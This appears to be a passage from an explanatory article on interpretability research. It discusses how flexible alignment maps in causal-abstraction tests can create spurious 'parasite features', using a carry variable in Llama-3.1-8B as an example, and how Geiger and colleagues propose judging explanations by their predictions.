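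Suppose a network has a unit for the gender of a sentence's subject, with −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another unit determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man" gives activations of (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Replacing the man's value with the woman's along the direction (1, 1), halfway between the two units, changes the man's activations to (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". The gender unit has no effect on the verb, but this swap makes it look as if the network uses plural verbs for women.

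The researchers found a map that did this in Pythia-1b, a model that has learned ordinary English grammar. They call the result a parasite feature. The map was slightly more flexible than a rotation because it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. The researchers also proved that rotations alone can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

The second example is more plausible than the rule about women and plural verbs. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A language model might do the same, and an established set of interpretability tests includes the carry as a possible variable. Researchers had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B with a rotation. With the more flexible map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could swap "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 and change the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

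The researchers then removed the two directions they had found. Llama's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. The directions therefore seemed hardly necessary, though networks can compensate for damage, so the small drop doesn't prove that Llama never used them. But the researchers could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition would predict.

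Another reason for suspicion was that, in both examples, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. The researchers could line up the two directions when they studied subject-verb agreement in number, which the model really does carry out.

Makelov and colleagues had already raised a narrower version of the problem in 2024, warning that a swap can work by using a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that this is not always a fault, because a genuine variable may overlap with such a direction. The carry example is harder to defend in that way, because its two directions seem to have unrelated functions.

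### Several algorithms for one network

Even if a network genuinely matches one algorithm, it may match others too. For example, an adding network might have three units that copy X, Y and Z, and an output that adds them in a single step. Replacing the first two units' values with those from another input gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and replacing the last two gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. The algorithm that computes X + Y first and the one that computes Y + Z first both pass for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither sum before the final one. This is true even for the simplest kind of alignment map, which uses no rotation.

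Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found more generally that many algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a given network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map.

In the extreme case, the algorithm has no internal steps. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a list of a network's inputs and outputs is already a causal abstraction with two variables. It passes the test automatically because it has no internal variable to swap, but it provides no more information about the mechanism than matching behaviour does.

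Passing the test therefore shows that an algorithm is compatible with a network's causal structure, but other algorithms may also be compatible, and they need not conflict with it. In the three-unit network, each algorithm correctly predicts what happens after any swap of its own variable. An engineer could use either one, but would be wrong to say that the network adds X and Y first.

### Judging a map by what it predicts

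Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem as a new form of an old argument. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Many philosophers thought they could solve this problem by requiring the causal relations between the physical states to match those between the computational states. Sutter and colleagues proved that this requirement is not enough for neural networks.

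Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They say a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are even willing to permit every map. They think a network carries out an algorithm in a real, if minimal, sense if a map gives researchers perfect control over the network. But they do not think every algorithm a network carries out in this sense explains its behaviour.

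Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. One part computes whether the first pair matches. A separate part takes all four objects as input and produces the answer without using that result. A suitable map can still match this circuit to an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. It does so by changing the answer directly whenever it changes the result for the first pair. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation but doubt that it is a good explanation, since the circuit doesn't reach its answer by comparing two results.

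They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with untested inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. For a network to generalise in this way, new inputs must produce the right values of the variables that researchers have identified. A map that follows the network's own way of storing information might give reason to expect this, but one that depends on artificial codes does not.

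The theorem doesn't cover new kinds of input. The test with unfamiliar names supports Geiger and colleagues' standard, because maps that scored well on familiar names did badly on new ones and so would fail that standard. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to help predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

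Even with powerful maps, Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary interventions for the algorithm that copies the first object, but for other algorithms the maps scored over 80% on a random network and 100% on random language models. The reply is therefore too optimistic in saying, without this distinction, that the interventions could not be learned. The maps got those scores on inputs they had not seen in training, so testing on new examples of the same kind is too weak. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that matters, as the unfamiliar names did.

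In the carry example, the map worked on sums it had not been trained on, so predicting the results of more swaps would not have exposed the problem. But if Llama used this carry, removing it should have damaged Llama's addition, and it did not. This suggests that an explanation should also have to predict the effects of other interventions. Geiger and colleagues mostly discuss predictions about new inputs, but their standard can deal with parasite features if it covers both.

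This answers the practical part of the objection fairly well, because researchers can reject a map that makes bad predictions, but it gives them no rule for choosing maps in advance. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between tasks and between kinds of system, and nobody has settled how far a map must generalise before it counts as an explanation. Researchers also can't use their standard to choose between the two algorithms for the three-unit adding network, since both make correct predictions for every input.

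The belief-tracking study meets part of the standard. Prakash and colleagues tried some of their swaps on BigToM, a more varied set of stories that other researchers had generated with a language model. Swapping the last token in layers 33 to 51 again changed the answer to the other option in the base story, and swapping it after layer 59 changed the answer to the source story's. These ranges were close to the ones they had found before. The algorithm and its rough location therefore carried over to the new stories, but the precise alignment map did not, because the directions that held the labels were significantly different. Someone who wanted to monitor or change the model's record of a character's beliefs would have to find the directions again for each kind of story.
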